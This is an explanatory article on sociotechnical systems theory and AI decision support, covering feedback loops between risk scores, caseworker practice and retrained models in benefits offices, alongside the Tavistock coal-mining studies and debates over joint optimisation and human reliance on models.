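# Sociotechnical systems theory and AI decision support: how people, work practices and retrained models change one another

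## Decision support, retraining and the loop between them

Sociotechnical systems theory is a body of research on how people and technology work together in organisations. In this theory, the people in a workplace, the way they organise their work and the technology they use form a single sociotechnical system, and the whole system produces the result. A better machine can therefore make a workplace worse if it fits badly with the work around it, so researchers in this field recommend choosing the social and technical arrangements together, which they call joint optimisation.

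AI decision support is a recent application of sociotechnical systems theory, in which a model gives a score or a recommendation and a person makes the decision. Judges receive such advice about defendants, and child welfare workers about families. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) reports that American states are spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems to scan applications to the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, or food stamps), because they now face financial penalties if they make too many payment errors.

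Advice of this kind can change how people work. Their work leaves records, and an agency may train its next model on those records. Anyone who examines only the model or only the staff will miss that connection.

### From a case to a decision

A hypothetical benefits office pays food assistance to poor households and receives two thousand applications a month. Some contain an error, such as an income figure that is too low, that would lead the office to pay the wrong amount. The office has too few caseworkers to check every file closely, so it buys a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, to label each application "check closely" or "process as usual".

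The developer starts with several years of old applications. For each one, the database records some features (household size, declared income, rent, number of jobs in the past year) and whether the office found an error. Training means trying many versions of a formula on these files and keeping the one whose outputs come closest to the office's findings. The formula then produces a score for each new application, where 0.65 means an estimated 65% chance that the file contains an error.

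The office needs a threshold to turn scores into recommendations. If it sets the threshold at 0.5, the file at 0.65 gets a flag and a file at 0.45 does not. A lower threshold catches more errors but also flags more people whose applications are correct. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, calls the choice of threshold normative rather than empirical. In a benefits office, the choice also depends on workload, since a team that can check 300 files a month has little use for 600 flags.

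A caseworker then opens the flagged file and decides whether to approve it, correct the amount, ask for payslips or refuse. Sometimes the caseworker thinks the flag is mistaken and overrides the model by processing the file as usual. An override is any decision that departs from the model's recommendation, so closely checking an unflagged file is one too. The decision process is the whole route from application to final decision, including the model, the staff, the rules and the workload.

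Nevada and Michigan have tools much like this. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that Nevada has spent about $1 million on a system that assigns risk scores to potential errors in SNAP cases, so that staff can start with the likeliest ones. Michigan's tool, MiCARA, uses AI and fixed rules to look for inconsistencies before staff approve a case. It carried out 17,500 reviews within three months and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors. Officials in both states say the systems assist caseworkers and do not replace them.

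### Truth, label, prediction and decision

Much confusion about these systems comes from failing to distinguish the truth about a case, the model's prediction, the caseworker's decision and the label, which is the recorded answer that a model is trained to predict. Suppose an applicant works irregular shifts and has declared every dollar correctly, so the truth is that the file contains no error. The model gives the file a score of 0.65, which is above the threshold, so its prediction is "error". The caseworker asks for six months of payslips, but one of the employers has closed and the applicant misses the deadline, so the caseworker's decision is to refuse the application. The database entry reads "refused, income not verified", and two years later a developer assembling training data labels the case as an error because of it. The label matches the prediction and both are wrong, although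 nobody involved acted unreasonably.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put most of this into symbols. *Y* is the outcome. The model's prediction is *f*(*X*), where *X* is the set of recorded features. A person's prediction is *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), where *U* is information not in the database and *ε* is noise, such as fatigue or an applicant's manner. The decision *D* comes last and may rest on considerations other than risk, which in a court include deterrence and retribution.

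Their notation has no separate letter for the label, but their review shows why it needs one. Researchers who test criminal risk scores often measure reoffending as re-arrest or a new conviction, but many crimes go unreported, and how many are recorded depends partly on local police resources.

Benefits records have the same weakness, and they can be wrong very often. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 44% of SNAP denials are incorrect. Blake recalls that when Michigan reviewed 22,000 fraud determinations from an older system for detecting unemployment fraud, it found that 93% involved no fraud. A developer who had used those determinations as labels would have trained the next model on fraud cases that were mostly false.

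An accurate label can also leave out something important. The main SNAP payment error rate counts overpayments and underpayments, but not eligible people whom the state wrongly turned away, who are covered by a separate measure. Michael Ryan, a finance expert whom Blake quotes, points out that a state could improve its numbers while an eligible family goes without grocery money. A model trained only on payment errors would also miss wrongful refusals. Refusals cause a further problem, selective labels, in which some outcomes are known only for cases that received a certain decision.

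### The five links of the loop

Retraining means fitting a new version of a model to newer data, often produced by the office while the old version was in use. It can complete a feedback loop, a chain in which a model's output changes the data used to train it or its successor. The loop has five links: model output, human response, changed work practice, recorded data and retrained model.

The model output is the score or flag, and the human response is what a caseworker does with it in a single case. The output only loosely determines the response. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded mid-range scores, paid attention to very high and very low ones, and were unlikely to change a decision to match the score. In the first randomised field trial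 of a risk score in court, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss, judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time.

Responses that people repeat become a work practice, which is how a workplace actually does a task, whatever the written procedure. After six months, caseworkers in the imagined office might ask every flagged applicant for payslips and only glance at the other files, even though no manager told them to. Meyer (2024) argues in *Doing AI* that people do not simply add a decision aid to the way they already work. Some come to rely on the aid without examining the other information, and their skills may decline, while others ignore it. Meyer cites a review of decision support in clinics, which found that practitioners used it, on average, in only 34.2% of the events where they could have.

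Work practice then shapes the recorded data. Suppose 10% of applications contain an error, both among irregular shift workers and among everyone else, but the model mostly flags the shift workers. Caseworkers find 80% of the errors in files they check closely and 20% of those in files they glance at. If they closely check all the shift workers' files and only glance at the rest, the database will show errors in 8% of the shift workers' files and 2% of the others. The fourfold difference in the records does not exist among the applicants. A model retrained on these records will score shift workers even higher, or at least the records will provide no basis for scoring them lower.

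*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) explains that this kind of loop exists only when the newly available data depend on the decision. There would be no such loop if every case entered the training set with its features and label regardless of what the office decided. An office could partly achieve this by fully investigating a random sample of files each month, flagged or not, and keeping those results separate.

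Decisions can also affect the data in other ways. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a classification by Pagan and colleagues in which a decision may change the person, a recorded feature, the outcome, or the mix of people in the data. In the benefits office, a refused household might fall into debt, and the refusal might become an input to its next score. Similar households might stop applying and so drop out of the training data. Such effects may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time.

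Agencies rarely or never retrain some deployed tools, so the loop closes slowly or not at all. *Humanwashing* (2026) disputes the word *loop*, arguing that deployed decision systems apply models whose training is already over, and that systems that keep learning from human feedback are far from being used in consequential settings. The objection is fair if *loop* means a model that updates itself with every case, but it has less force when an agency orders a new version every few years, because the old model has influenced the records from those years.

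The loop may stay open for many tools used in criminal justice. Most risk instruments in the field appear to rest on older statistical methods, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, and one of the most widely used dates from the 1990s. The Public Safety Assessment, an American pretrial tool, uses nine factors with weights that its developers appear to have rounded to whole numbers. Such weights stay the same until somebody estimates them again. A model that isn't updated can become less accurate. Meyer gives the example of Google Flu Trends, which predicted seasonal flu from search terms quite well at first but later greatly overestimated the number of cases. People also keep adapting to a fixed model, so the loop's first four links operate even if the model is never retrained.

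### Measures of group fairness

A classifier can perform well on average and still treat groups differently. For example, the office's 2,000 applications could be split into two groups of 1,000, with 200 applications in group A and 100 in group B actually containing an error. Four fractions describe how the flags are distributed.

| Measure | Fraction | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | flagged cases ÷ all cases | 200 ÷ 1,000 = 20% | 150 ÷ 1,000 = 15% |
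| False positive rate | flagged cases without an error ÷ all cases without an error | 80 ÷ 800 = 10% | 90 ÷ 900 = 10% |
| True positive rate | flagged cases with an error ÷ all cases with an error | 120 ÷ 200 = 60% | 60 ÷ 100 = 60% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | flagged cases without an error ÷ all flagged cases | 80 ÷ 200 = 40% | 90 ÷ 150 = 60% |

This classifier has the same false positive rate and true positive rate in each group, but group A faces more checks, and a flag in group B is more often mistaken. When the true rate of errors differs between groups, a classifier generally cannot make all four measures equal. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the best-known conflict, which is between equal false and true positive rates (equalized odds) and flags that are right equally often in each group (predictive parity).

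Which measure to prioritize depends on how a flag affects people, since it can lead to a short phone call or delay a month's food money.

Overall accuracy, the share of all cases that the model gets right, is a poor substitute for any of these. The classifier in the table gets 85.5% of the applications right, but a model that never flagged anyone would get 85% right.

The choice of fairness measure can also determine whether a real tool is judged fair. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a review of 11 studies of pretrial instruments that found them about equally valid across racial and ethnic groups, although three of the studies reported lower validity for defendants of colour. That assessment used predictive parity, and they warn that equalized odds might well have led to a different conclusion.

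Only the share flagged can be calculated just by counting flags. The other three fractions require the truth about each case. An office usually has labels instead, so errors in the labels carry over into the fairness figures. Outsiders often lack even these figures. According to Blake, Michigan has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a case incorrectly. The same fractions can be calculated for the final decisions, with refusals in place of flags, and the results may differ from those for the classifier.

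### Language models as advisers

Language models, which generate text, now give advice alongside the older scoring tools. For example, Arab Times' *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026) reported on 10 March 2026 that Nevada's unemployment agency was rolling out a Google-run tool for appeals against benefit decisions. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* describes the planned procedure. A referee, who is a state employee, still hears the appeal. The tool then processes the evidence, checks the relevant law and drafts a ruling, which the referee must sign off. Officials said that a draft could take five minutes, compared with ten minutes to several hours for a person. Human review would add ten to thirty minutes.

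The referee receives a finished argument instead of a flag, with no score or threshold. The distinction between truth and label still applies. Google's contract required a 90% success rate, and a ruling counted as a success when state workers deemed it correct. The figure therefore measures agreement with the staff, which is worth knowing but is weaker evidence than a finding that the rulings were legally correct.

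Past decisions can also influence a tool's output without retraining. According to Fordham IPLJ's *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024), the plan was for the tool to look up material in the agency's database and compare each hearing with previous cases. If the agency adds newly signed rulings to that database, a draft that a referee approves on Monday could influence another draft on Tuesday.

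## The sociotechnical tradition and joint optimisation

Sociotechnical systems theory began in the late 1940s, when researchers studied how new machines affected existing jobs in British coal mines. Its central idea, joint optimisation, took its present form in the 1960s, when the same researchers began redesigning jobs in Norwegian factories.

### Self-managing groups in the mines

Coal was Britain's chief source of power after the Second World War, but the newly nationalised industry was struggling. Productivity was not keeping pace with mechanisation, miners were leaving for factory jobs, and absence among those who stayed averaged 20%. This is an insider's account, from *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981) by Eric Trist, one of the theory's founders and a social scientist at the Tavistock Institute, a research centre in London.

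In about 1949 Ken Bamforth, a former miner who was training at the institute, went back to the South Yorkshire colliery where he had worked. Better roof control had made it possible to mine short faces in a new seam there, the Haighmoor. Small groups ran the whole job, swapping roles and shifts with very little supervision. Absence was low, accidents were rare and output was high, while the rest of the pit had the industry's usual troubles. The area manager had thought of the technical layout, and the men had proposed how to staff it.

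The men told the researchers that they had revived an older practice. Before mechanisation, small groups had been responsible for the whole cycle of getting coal. Longwall mining, in which machinery works along one long face, needed many more men at once, and managers gave each man a single task. Supervisors then had to coordinate the work, as the groups had once done for themselves, and Trist describes their supervision as coercive. Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems*, a podcast episode about Trist and Bamforth's 1951 article on longwall mining, describes the article's subject as a technological change that "tore apart" an existing social structure.

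The regional coal board stopped the Haighmoor research and did not want the article to mention the seam. Its members were tightening managerial control to speed up mechanisation, and they feared what would follow if groups became more independent. They also argued that self-managing groups might succeed on short faces but could never run a longwall.

They were wrong about that, and the older practice may have been more durable than the Haighmoor story suggests. Allsop and Wray (2012), in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, argue that miners' groups kept their autonomy through changes in pay and several new technologies, and lost it only when full automation and surveillance arrived together. Trist's colleague Hugh Murray later found quite a few agreements for self-managing longwall teams from the mid-1950s in the archives. Longwall machinery made such groups harder to sustain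 but did not rule them out.

### Fourteen groups against one team

In the Durham coalfield the researchers found longwalls run by self-managing teams, an arrangement miners called composite working. *Alternative Work Organizations*, a revised version of two chapters from a 1963 book by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, compares one of these teams with a conventional longwall at a neighbouring pit. Both worked the same seam with the same cutting technology and followed the same daily cycle over three shifts, in which men undercut the coal, blasted it loose, shovelled it onto a conveyor and moved the equipment forward for the next cut.

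The conventional longwall had 38 men in 14 groups, each with one main task and its own pay. Cuttermen were paid by the yard, so they did not mind leaving some coal for others to dig out. Fillers, who shovelled the coal, thought about tonnage and worried little about whether their roof supports would obstruct the next shift. The composite longwall had 41 men in one team, who shared their earnings equally and rotated between tasks and shifts under a system of their own.

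| Measure | 14 groups | One team |
|---|---|---|
| Face time spent on work outside the normal cycle | 32% | under 1% |
| Cycles running late at the end of the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Weeks worked before losing a cut | 12 | 65 |
| Absence for all reasons | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Absence because of accidents | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Output as a share of estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

The extra work in the first row accounts for much of the rest of the table. The conventional groups spent 32% of their time on it. Only 7 percentage points of that had unavoidable causes, and the other 25 were work that one group had created for another. Nobody objected, because the men who inherited the extra work were paid for it. Supervisors spent their days bargaining over a price list with 170 items. The composite team's list had seven, and its pit needed one fewer shift official.

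The conventional longwall produced 3.5 tons per man per shift and the composite one 5.3, but these figures are not directly comparable because the composite team had a thicker coal seam and better haulage. Trist and colleagues therefore estimated what each longwall could have produced in its own conditions. The conventional longwall reached 67% of its potential with no allowance for haulage problems and 78% with full allowance. Full allowance is generous, since some of these problems arose because managers kept taking maintenance workers away to rescue late cycles.

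This comparison still covers only one longwall of each kind, which the researchers had picked as extremes of work organisation. They thought it could establish the direction of the effect but perhaps not its size, and they expected the best conventional longwalls to beat the weaker composite ones. Trist was less careful in 1981, writing that output in Durham was 25% higher than on a face "similar in every respect" except work organisation. But the two faces had coal of different thickness, one had worse haulage and, most importantly, the men were paid differently.

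### From goodness of fit to joint optimisation

In the early studies, Trist and his colleagues held that economic performance and job satisfaction depended on the "goodness of fit" between people and equipment. Fred Emery, an Australian researcher who had joined the Tavistock, replaced that phrase with "joint optimisation" in connection with the Norwegian Industrial Democracy project, which began in 1962.

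The project started when part of the Norwegian trade union movement demanded workers' control of industry, and the national confederations of employers and unions asked researchers to look into it. Some companies already had workers on their boards. The researchers found that people valued these directors but that they had no effect on performance or on how alienated workers felt on the shop floor. They proposed giving workers a direct part in decisions about their own jobs, and set up four field experiments, three of which lasted. The researchers had studied arrangements that miners invented in Durham, but in Norway they had to help design new ones, so they needed a principle for choosing between designs.

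That principle was joint optimisation. Trist reasons that a workplace has a technical system, which obeys the laws of nature, and a social system, which consists of people with purposes. The two differ in kind, but each needs the other to turn an input into an output. Optimising either system alone therefore leaves the whole worse than it could have been.

The change of wording matters in practice. An office can achieve a kind of fit by training its staff to suit software it has already bought, but joint optimisation requires that the choice of software be open too. Sociotechnical designers have not always managed this. In *Advancing socio-technical systems thinking*, Davis, Challenger and colleagues (2014) acknowledge a common criticism that much of their field's work on information technology has rearranged jobs around a system or won users over to it, with little influence on the system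 itself.

The hypothetical benefits office shows why the two choices may need to go together. Its old tool only flags files. A new tool also marks the entry that looks doubtful, such as the rent, but it flags more files. Under the old work practice, caseworkers recheck every flagged file in full. Under a new practice, they phone the applicant about the doubtful entry and do not recheck the rest. The invented figures below show how many files out of every 100 the office decides correctly.

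| | Old practice: recheck the whole file | New practice: phone about one entry |
|---|---|---|
| **Old tool: flags the file** | 80 | 74 |
| **New tool: marks the entry** | 76 | 90 |

With the new tool and the old practice, caseworkers have more files to recheck in full, so they run out of time and the result falls to 76. With the new practice and the old tool, they phone applicants without knowing which entry to ask about, and the result falls to 74. With both changes, each call is short and concerns the right entry, and the result rises to 90.

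Now suppose a careful manager tries one change at a time and keeps only what improves the result. The new tool alone gives 76 against the current 80, so the manager rejects it. The new practice alone gives 74, so the manager rejects that too. The order of the trials makes no difference. Both trials are accurate, but the office stays at 80 and the manager never learns that making both changes together would give 90.

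Adding the separate effects would not have predicted the 90 either. The new tool alone lowers the result by 4 files and the new practice alone lowers it by 6, so if the effects merely added up, making both changes would give 80 − 4 − 6 = 70. The actual result is 20 higher, a difference statisticians call an interaction. It can be calculated from the table as 90 − 76 − 74 + 80 = 20.

Separate trials can work in other workplaces. If the new tool alone had scored 84, the manager would have kept it, then tried the new practice and reached 90. Separate trials fail when the interaction is so strong that each change does harm without the other. Testing every pair avoids this problem but takes more tests. An office with five possible tools and four possible practices, including those already in use, would need 20 tests to cover every pair, but only eight to test the current arrangement and each single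 change to it.

The Durham comparison fills only one row of such a table, because both longwalls used much the same machinery. It is evidence that work organisation can matter a great deal when the technology stays the same, but it cannot show that the best organisation depends on the technology, which is the stronger claim behind joint optimisation.

The early researchers' evidence for the stronger claim was mostly case histories. Trist describes a British steel company that planned to build the most modern steelworks in Europe and to hold workshops where managers, foremen and operators would work out new roles to suit it. The site turned out to be marshy, costs soared and the workshops never took place. Managers hurriedly brought back the old roles alongside the new equipment, and Trist calls the consequences severe. The story fits the theory well, but Trist gives no figures, and the delays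 and extra costs would have hurt the steelworks however its work was organised.

### Cherns's principles and decision aids

In 1976 Albert Cherns, an associate of the Tavistock Institute, condensed its experience into nine design principles, which Mumford (2006) sets out in *The story of socio-technical design*. Cherns was thinking mainly of factories, but four of the principles apply readily to a model that advises a caseworker.

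Minimal critical specification means that designers should specify only what is essential. People often interpret it as giving a team clear objectives and letting its members decide how to meet them. For example, a benefits office might insist on a written reason for every refusal but let caseworkers decide in what order to read a file and when to look at the score. Deciding what is essential is the hard part. Two households in the same circumstances should receive the same amount of food assistance, so a benefits office cannot give its caseworkers as much freedom as a mine could give a team that was deciding whose turn it was to shovel.

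Cherns also wanted teams to control *variances*, the sociotechnical term for departures from the expected standard, near their source. The team that meets a variance should deal with it whenever possible. On the conventional longwall in Durham, by contrast, fillers left an average of 11% of the coal on the face, and managers paid the next shift to clear it and sent in extra men to catch up.

When a decision aid makes an error, the person nearest to it is often a caseworker, who might notice that the software has read a monthly wage as a weekly one. The caseworker could end the problem there by correcting the entry, but if only the vendor can correct it, the wrong figure may lead to a refusal and then an appeal, and may end up in the next model's training data. Davis and colleagues cite research that links letting employees solve problems at source to higher productivity, motivation and well-being.

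Cherns argues that information should go first to where people need it to act. Mumford observes that bureaucratic companies collect figures on the efficiency of their lower ranks and give them to management, when the work group should see them first. The same applies to the results of decisions. A caseworker who never hears that an appeal has overturned a refusal cannot learn which flags to distrust, even if head office has complete appeal statistics.

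Incompletion is the principle that design never finishes, because new demands keep changing the work. STS Roundtable's *Our Evolving Heritage of STSD* connects it with minimal critical specification, which fixes only the essentials of a design and so leaves options open for future staff and unforeseen events. An agency that buys a model, trains its staff once and closes the project violates this principle. Following the principle makes evaluation harder, however, because results from a trial of last year's tool and work practice may be of little use in judging this year's.

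The other five principles include teaching people several skills, drawing boundaries between teams and rewarding the behaviour that the design depends on. *The Principles of Sociotechnical Design*, an online summary of Cherns's paper, points out that Cherns defended giving front-line workers more control on grounds of efficiency and reliability, not morality. Cherns left others to work out how to apply the principles, and later researchers have worked on this for many technologies, including AI.

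### Mumford's computer projects and the decline of the movement

One of Cherns's principles, compatibility, is that anyone who wants a democratic workplace must design it democratically. Enid Mumford, a British researcher, applied this idea to office computers from the 1960s onwards. Most of her 1970s projects concerned clerical staff whose employers were introducing systems for invoicing, stock control or sales accounts.

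Mumford's method put future users in charge of much of the design. A group drawn from all levels of a department rethought its jobs and procedures before the system arrived, while systems analysts advised on technical questions. The groups tried to give human and technical needs equal weight, and typically introduced teamwork, a wider range of skills and some self-management. Mumford used the method with Rolls-Royce, the chemical company ICI, and several large banks and hospitals.

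Her project at the Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer maker, came closest to modern decision support. In the early 1980s the company was developing XSEL, an expert system (a program that applies rules taken from human specialists), to help sales staff put together computer systems for customers around the world. The sales force was powerful enough to make the project fail, so the company needed its cooperation, and staff took part in the design.

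Mumford reports that these projects ended successfully and that the companies used the designs. However, she was judging her own work, and her history contains no measurements comparable to those from Durham. She is also frank about the employers' motives. Many knew little about computers, worried about how trade unions would react and wanted their staff to accept the new system.

The wider movement flourished in the same decade. The Norwegian experiments had little influence on the rest of Norwegian industry, but Swedish employers and unions took up the approach, and by 1973 Sweden had between 500 and 1,000 projects to improve work. Mumford attributes this popularity largely to the labour market, because industry was expanding and firms that had trouble finding staff were afraid of losing the people they had.

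In the 1980s, recession ended the labour shortages, and companies turned to cutting costs. Sociotechnical projects now looked expensive and risky. Computers made many clerical jobs more routine, and car makers adopted lean production, which kept a limited form of teamwork but standardised the work and made it faster and more stressful. "Business process reengineering" and mass redundancies followed in the 1990s. The movement also had weaknesses of its own. Few unions had ever supported it, many projects depended on a single enthusiastic manager, and the international council that had spread its ideas broke up in the early 1980s without preparing any successors.

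If Mumford is right that firms adopted the designs when workers were hard to replace and dropped them when replacements were easy to find, the decline is poor evidence that the designs did not work. This still leaves open why companies desperate to cut costs would give up a method with gains as large as those in Durham. Trist attributes this to power. In the 1950s, workers at a textile mill in Ahmedabad, India, successfully took charge of groups of looms, but other mills did not copy them. Years later, the leader of the city's textile union told Trist that the other owners had not wanted to share power. The gains elsewhere may also have been smaller. The evidence is too thin to decide between these explanations, and accounts differ even about the Ahmedabad mill. Mumford writes that the old methods had returned by 1963, whereas Trist reports that this happened only in the sheds with non-automatic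 looms and that the automatic sheds kept both the group method and their high performance.

### Pay and harder work as rival explanations

John Kelly doubted that better-designed jobs had produced the gains. In *Job redesign*, a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, Kelly (1979) examined sociotechnical theory and two other theories of how to improve work. He saw strong similarities between all three and scientific management, the older school that divided work into small, closely supervised tasks, although they were supposed to have broken with it. Kelly argues that, for all but a minority of employees, performance rose because of changes in pay, tighter control, job cuts and better methods, and that workers often had to work harder or lost their jobs as a result. He tested this account on published cases and new material, and judged that it explained them better than the established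 theories did, although it had methodological and conceptual shortcomings of its own.

The main Durham comparison is very vulnerable to this objection. On the conventional longwall, men could leave work for another group without being worse off themselves. On the composite one, 42% of possible earnings depended on the team's output, and a fixed minimum already covered any extra tasks, so unnecessary work brought in no money and delayed everyone's bonus. That incentive alone might explain much of the fall in extra work from 32% of face time to under 1%. The composite longwall also saved labour, needing one fewer shift official and no reinforcements, whereas the conventional one needed an average of 6% more labour each week.

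Trist and colleagues also compared the composite team with a neighbouring one that worked the same seam with the same equipment. This is a better test than the first comparison because both teams had the same pay agreement. Men in the neighbouring team tended to keep to one job and one place, while those in the original team moved around freely. The more flexible team consistently extracted 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal, or 20 to 30 tons a week, and its absence rate was 8%, compared with 10% in the neighbouring team.

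The difference grew when conditions worsened. In the last five months or so, the coal got thinner, the stone got thicker and managers ordered a deeper cut, so the men had much more to move. One-day absences doubled in the team with fixed jobs but did not change significantly in the flexible one. The researchers thought rotation had spread the heaviest work across the flexible team. That team was also willing to take two or three shifts to clear a backlog, whereas each shift in the other team tried to clear everything it had inherited before going home.

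Pay cannot account for these differences, so work organisation had some effect of its own. But a gap of 2 or 3 points in output is far smaller than the 17 points between the conventional and composite longwalls. Kelly's supporters could reasonably conclude that pay explained most of the larger gap. A defender of the theory could reply that the team with fixed jobs was already largely self-managing, so the two teams differed less in how they were organised. To settle the matter, the researchers would have needed 14 separate groups with shared pay, or a single team with separate pay for each task, and they had neither.

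There is some evidence that self-managing groups can do well without a bonus. Trist describes groups of 20 to 25 miners in the East Midlands who all earned the same daily wage and whose productivity was "unusually and consistently high". Trist gives no figures, though, and the groups were using a new method of continuous mining that may have raised output by itself. Their later history supports Kelly's view that pay is important. The regional union negotiated special rates for men who operated new equipment, which divided the groups. Bonuses for particular classes of worker divided them further, and within a year or two the conventional system was back.

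Sociotechnical theorists can accept much of this, because they count pay as part of the social system. Emery's 1959 model of the workplace put methods of payment there, together with roles, supervision and work culture. Shared pay was therefore one of the arrangements that had to suit the machinery, so its success does not count against joint optimisation. Kelly's evidence is more damaging to a claim often made alongside the theory, that people produced more because their work had become more satisfying. It also matters in practice, because a benefits office could give its caseworkers an excellent tool and plenty of discretion and see no improvement if their bonus still depended on how many files they closed.

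The charge that composite working meant harder work is more difficult to judge. Men on the composite longwall spent almost all their time on the main tasks. During the final months the fillers handled 17.5 tons per shift, much of it stone for which they earned no bonus, though this load was largely due to geology and the managers' decision to cut deeper. Over the main comparison, the composite team lost less than half as many shifts to accidents and about half as many to sickness and similar causes, which is evidence against the idea that its men were simply wearing themselves out. However, absence is an imperfect measure of strain, since men who share their earnings may press one another to turn up.

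### Whose optimum?

Kelly also questioned the assumption that redesigning jobs serves workers and employers alike, and the coal studies give some grounds for doubt. The composite team was producing more coal with fewer absences, but both the National Coal Board and the union considered other things more important. According to Trist, nobody disputed the Durham researchers' results when they reported to the board in 1958, but the board was busy closing uneconomic pits and protecting a national pay agreement, and did not want to upset the union. The union was also cautious because, according to Mumford, group working conflicted with wage negotiations based on the traditional division of jobs.

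"Optimal" means little until somebody has chosen what to measure, and sociotechnical writers disagree about who should choose. For Mumford, the theory's main values were humane work and democracy, and the employees affected by a system should define their own needs. Cherns argued from efficiency, although one of his nine principles calls for jobs that are reasonably demanding and offer learning, social support and some power to make decisions. In the United States, managers usually started sociotechnical projects without involving workers or unions. Norwegian law settled part of the question by giving workers the right, from 1976, to demand jobs that met a similar list of psychological requirements.

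Mumford's design groups consisted of the people who would use a system, which in a benefits office means the staff. Decision support also affects applicants, who do not use the model or work for the agency but lose their food money when the decision process goes wrong. In the worked example, the new tool and the new practice together produced 90 correct decisions out of 100. That would please managers, and caseworkers might well prefer a short phone call to rechecking an entire file. But an applicant who works irregular shifts and cannot answer the phone during office hours might be better off under the old arrangement. If the office counted the eligible households it had wrongly refused, instead of correct decisions overall, a different combination of tool and practice might do best.

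## How people and work practices adapt to a model

When an agency installs a model without redesigning the work around it, the staff redesign that work themselves. Individual caseworkers decide in each case how far to trust the score. Over a few months, the team also settles who looks at the score, when they look at it, and what they must do when the model flags a case. Managers rarely plan these changes and may not know about them, but the changes can determine whether the model helps.

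### Over-reliance, under-reliance and selective reliance

A caseworker over-relies on a model when they follow a wrong recommendation they would have caught by checking the file properly. They under-rely on it when they reject a correct recommendation in favour of a worse judgement. Agencies that keep a person in charge usually hope for selective reliance, where staff follow the model when it is right and override it when it is wrong.

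The share of recommendations that staff follow is weak evidence of which of these is happening. Suppose the model in the imagined benefits office is right on 80 of every 100 files, and each file has only two possible outcomes. Two caseworkers each decide 100 files and follow the model on 80 of them. One overrides exactly the 20 wrong recommendations and gets every file right. The other overrides 20 files with no sense of where the model goes wrong. On average, 4 of those overrides correct an error and 16 introduce one, which leaves 68 correct decisions, compared with 80 for someone who followed every recommendation.

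Some experts know when to override a model. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) summarise research by De-Arteaga and colleagues on a child welfare hotline. Workers there were less likely to follow the tool when the score they saw was a wrong estimate of the risk, even when an override required a supervisor's approval. They may have recognised the errors because they heard the callers and so had information that the model lacked. But Lee and colleagues also cite work by Sele and Chugunova, who found that people monitoring automated decisions were less likely to step in on the least accurate recommendations. According to Meyer, studies find fairly consistently that a person with an aid does no better than the better of the two would do alone.

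Terms such as under-reliance also make sense only if the person is pursuing the goal the model was built for. Stevenson and Doleac found that after Virginia courts introduced risk scores for sentencing, higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but judges were lenient towards young defendants with high scores. If the only aim is to predict reoffending, that leniency is under-reliance, but a judge may understand the score and still be lenient because they think young people deserve a second chance.

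### Why reliance shifts

In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people discounted an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it err, even when it still outperformed the human alternative. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. Logg and colleagues found the reverse, algorithm appreciation, among lay people, who gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to equivalent advice from a person. The same caseworker could show both, trusting a model too much at first and losing that trust after a week in which it makes several mistakes.

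In many jobs, people are more likely to notice a model's false alarms than the errors it misses. A caseworker who closely checks a flagged file and finds nothing wrong soon learns that the flag was mistaken. When the model fails to flag a file that contains an error, the caseworker only glances at the file, and the error may never be found. Staff therefore regularly see reasons to distrust flags but hardly any to distrust the absence of one, so the same person can easily rely too little on the model's warnings and too much on its all-clears.

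Checking takes time, so people with heavy workloads tend to choose whichever response is quicker. A busy caseworker will be tempted to dismiss a flag that requires an hour of paperwork, but also to sign a refusal that the software has already drafted. Lee and colleagues cite laboratory research in which participants under time pressure anchored on the score they were shown.

Accountability also affects whether people override a model. When an agency requires a supervisor's approval for overrides but nothing for agreement, agreeing is easier. A caseworker can also blame the software after following a wrong flag, but not after overriding a correct one. Jolly and colleagues, cited by Lee and colleagues, found that people working with algorithms that restricted their autonomy tended to shift responsibility away from themselves. Asking for a written reason whether caseworkers agree or override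 would remove the imbalance but add paperwork.

Pay can affect whether staff look for a model's errors. A bonus for accuracy, unlike one for closing files, gives them a reason to look, but only if someone later finds out which decisions were right. In a benefits office, that may require an appeal.

### Admissions officers and two rival scores

Lee and colleagues tested how much a particular score matters in a real decision process. In the 2021–22 admissions cycle, officers at a highly selective American university saw a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant that estimated their chance of admission from the university's past decisions. Standardised tests had become optional, applications had risen, and the university wanted help directing its officers' attention. The score alone did not advance or eliminate any applicant.

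The researchers used the same method to train one model on the previous year's regular applicants and another on those from the previous two years. The models had similar overall accuracy but gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants. Officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random for each applicant, and did not know which model had produced it. This design avoids an ethical problem because nobody received a score from a model that the researchers knew to be worse.

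Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, the university admitted about 4.4% when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The estimated effect of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Lee and colleagues conclude that decisions were largely insensitive to the choice of score, and that their data rule out effects larger than roughly one percentage point. A modest influence is still possible, since an effect of one point would raise a 4% chance of admission by a quarter.

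If the scores swayed officers, a wider gap between them should have swayed officers more, but there is no evidence that it did. When officers saw the higher score, applicants did better if the models were three points apart but worse if they were five points apart. The paper's table gives some of these differences the wrong sign, as the admission rates beside them show, but correcting the signs does not produce a steady pattern.

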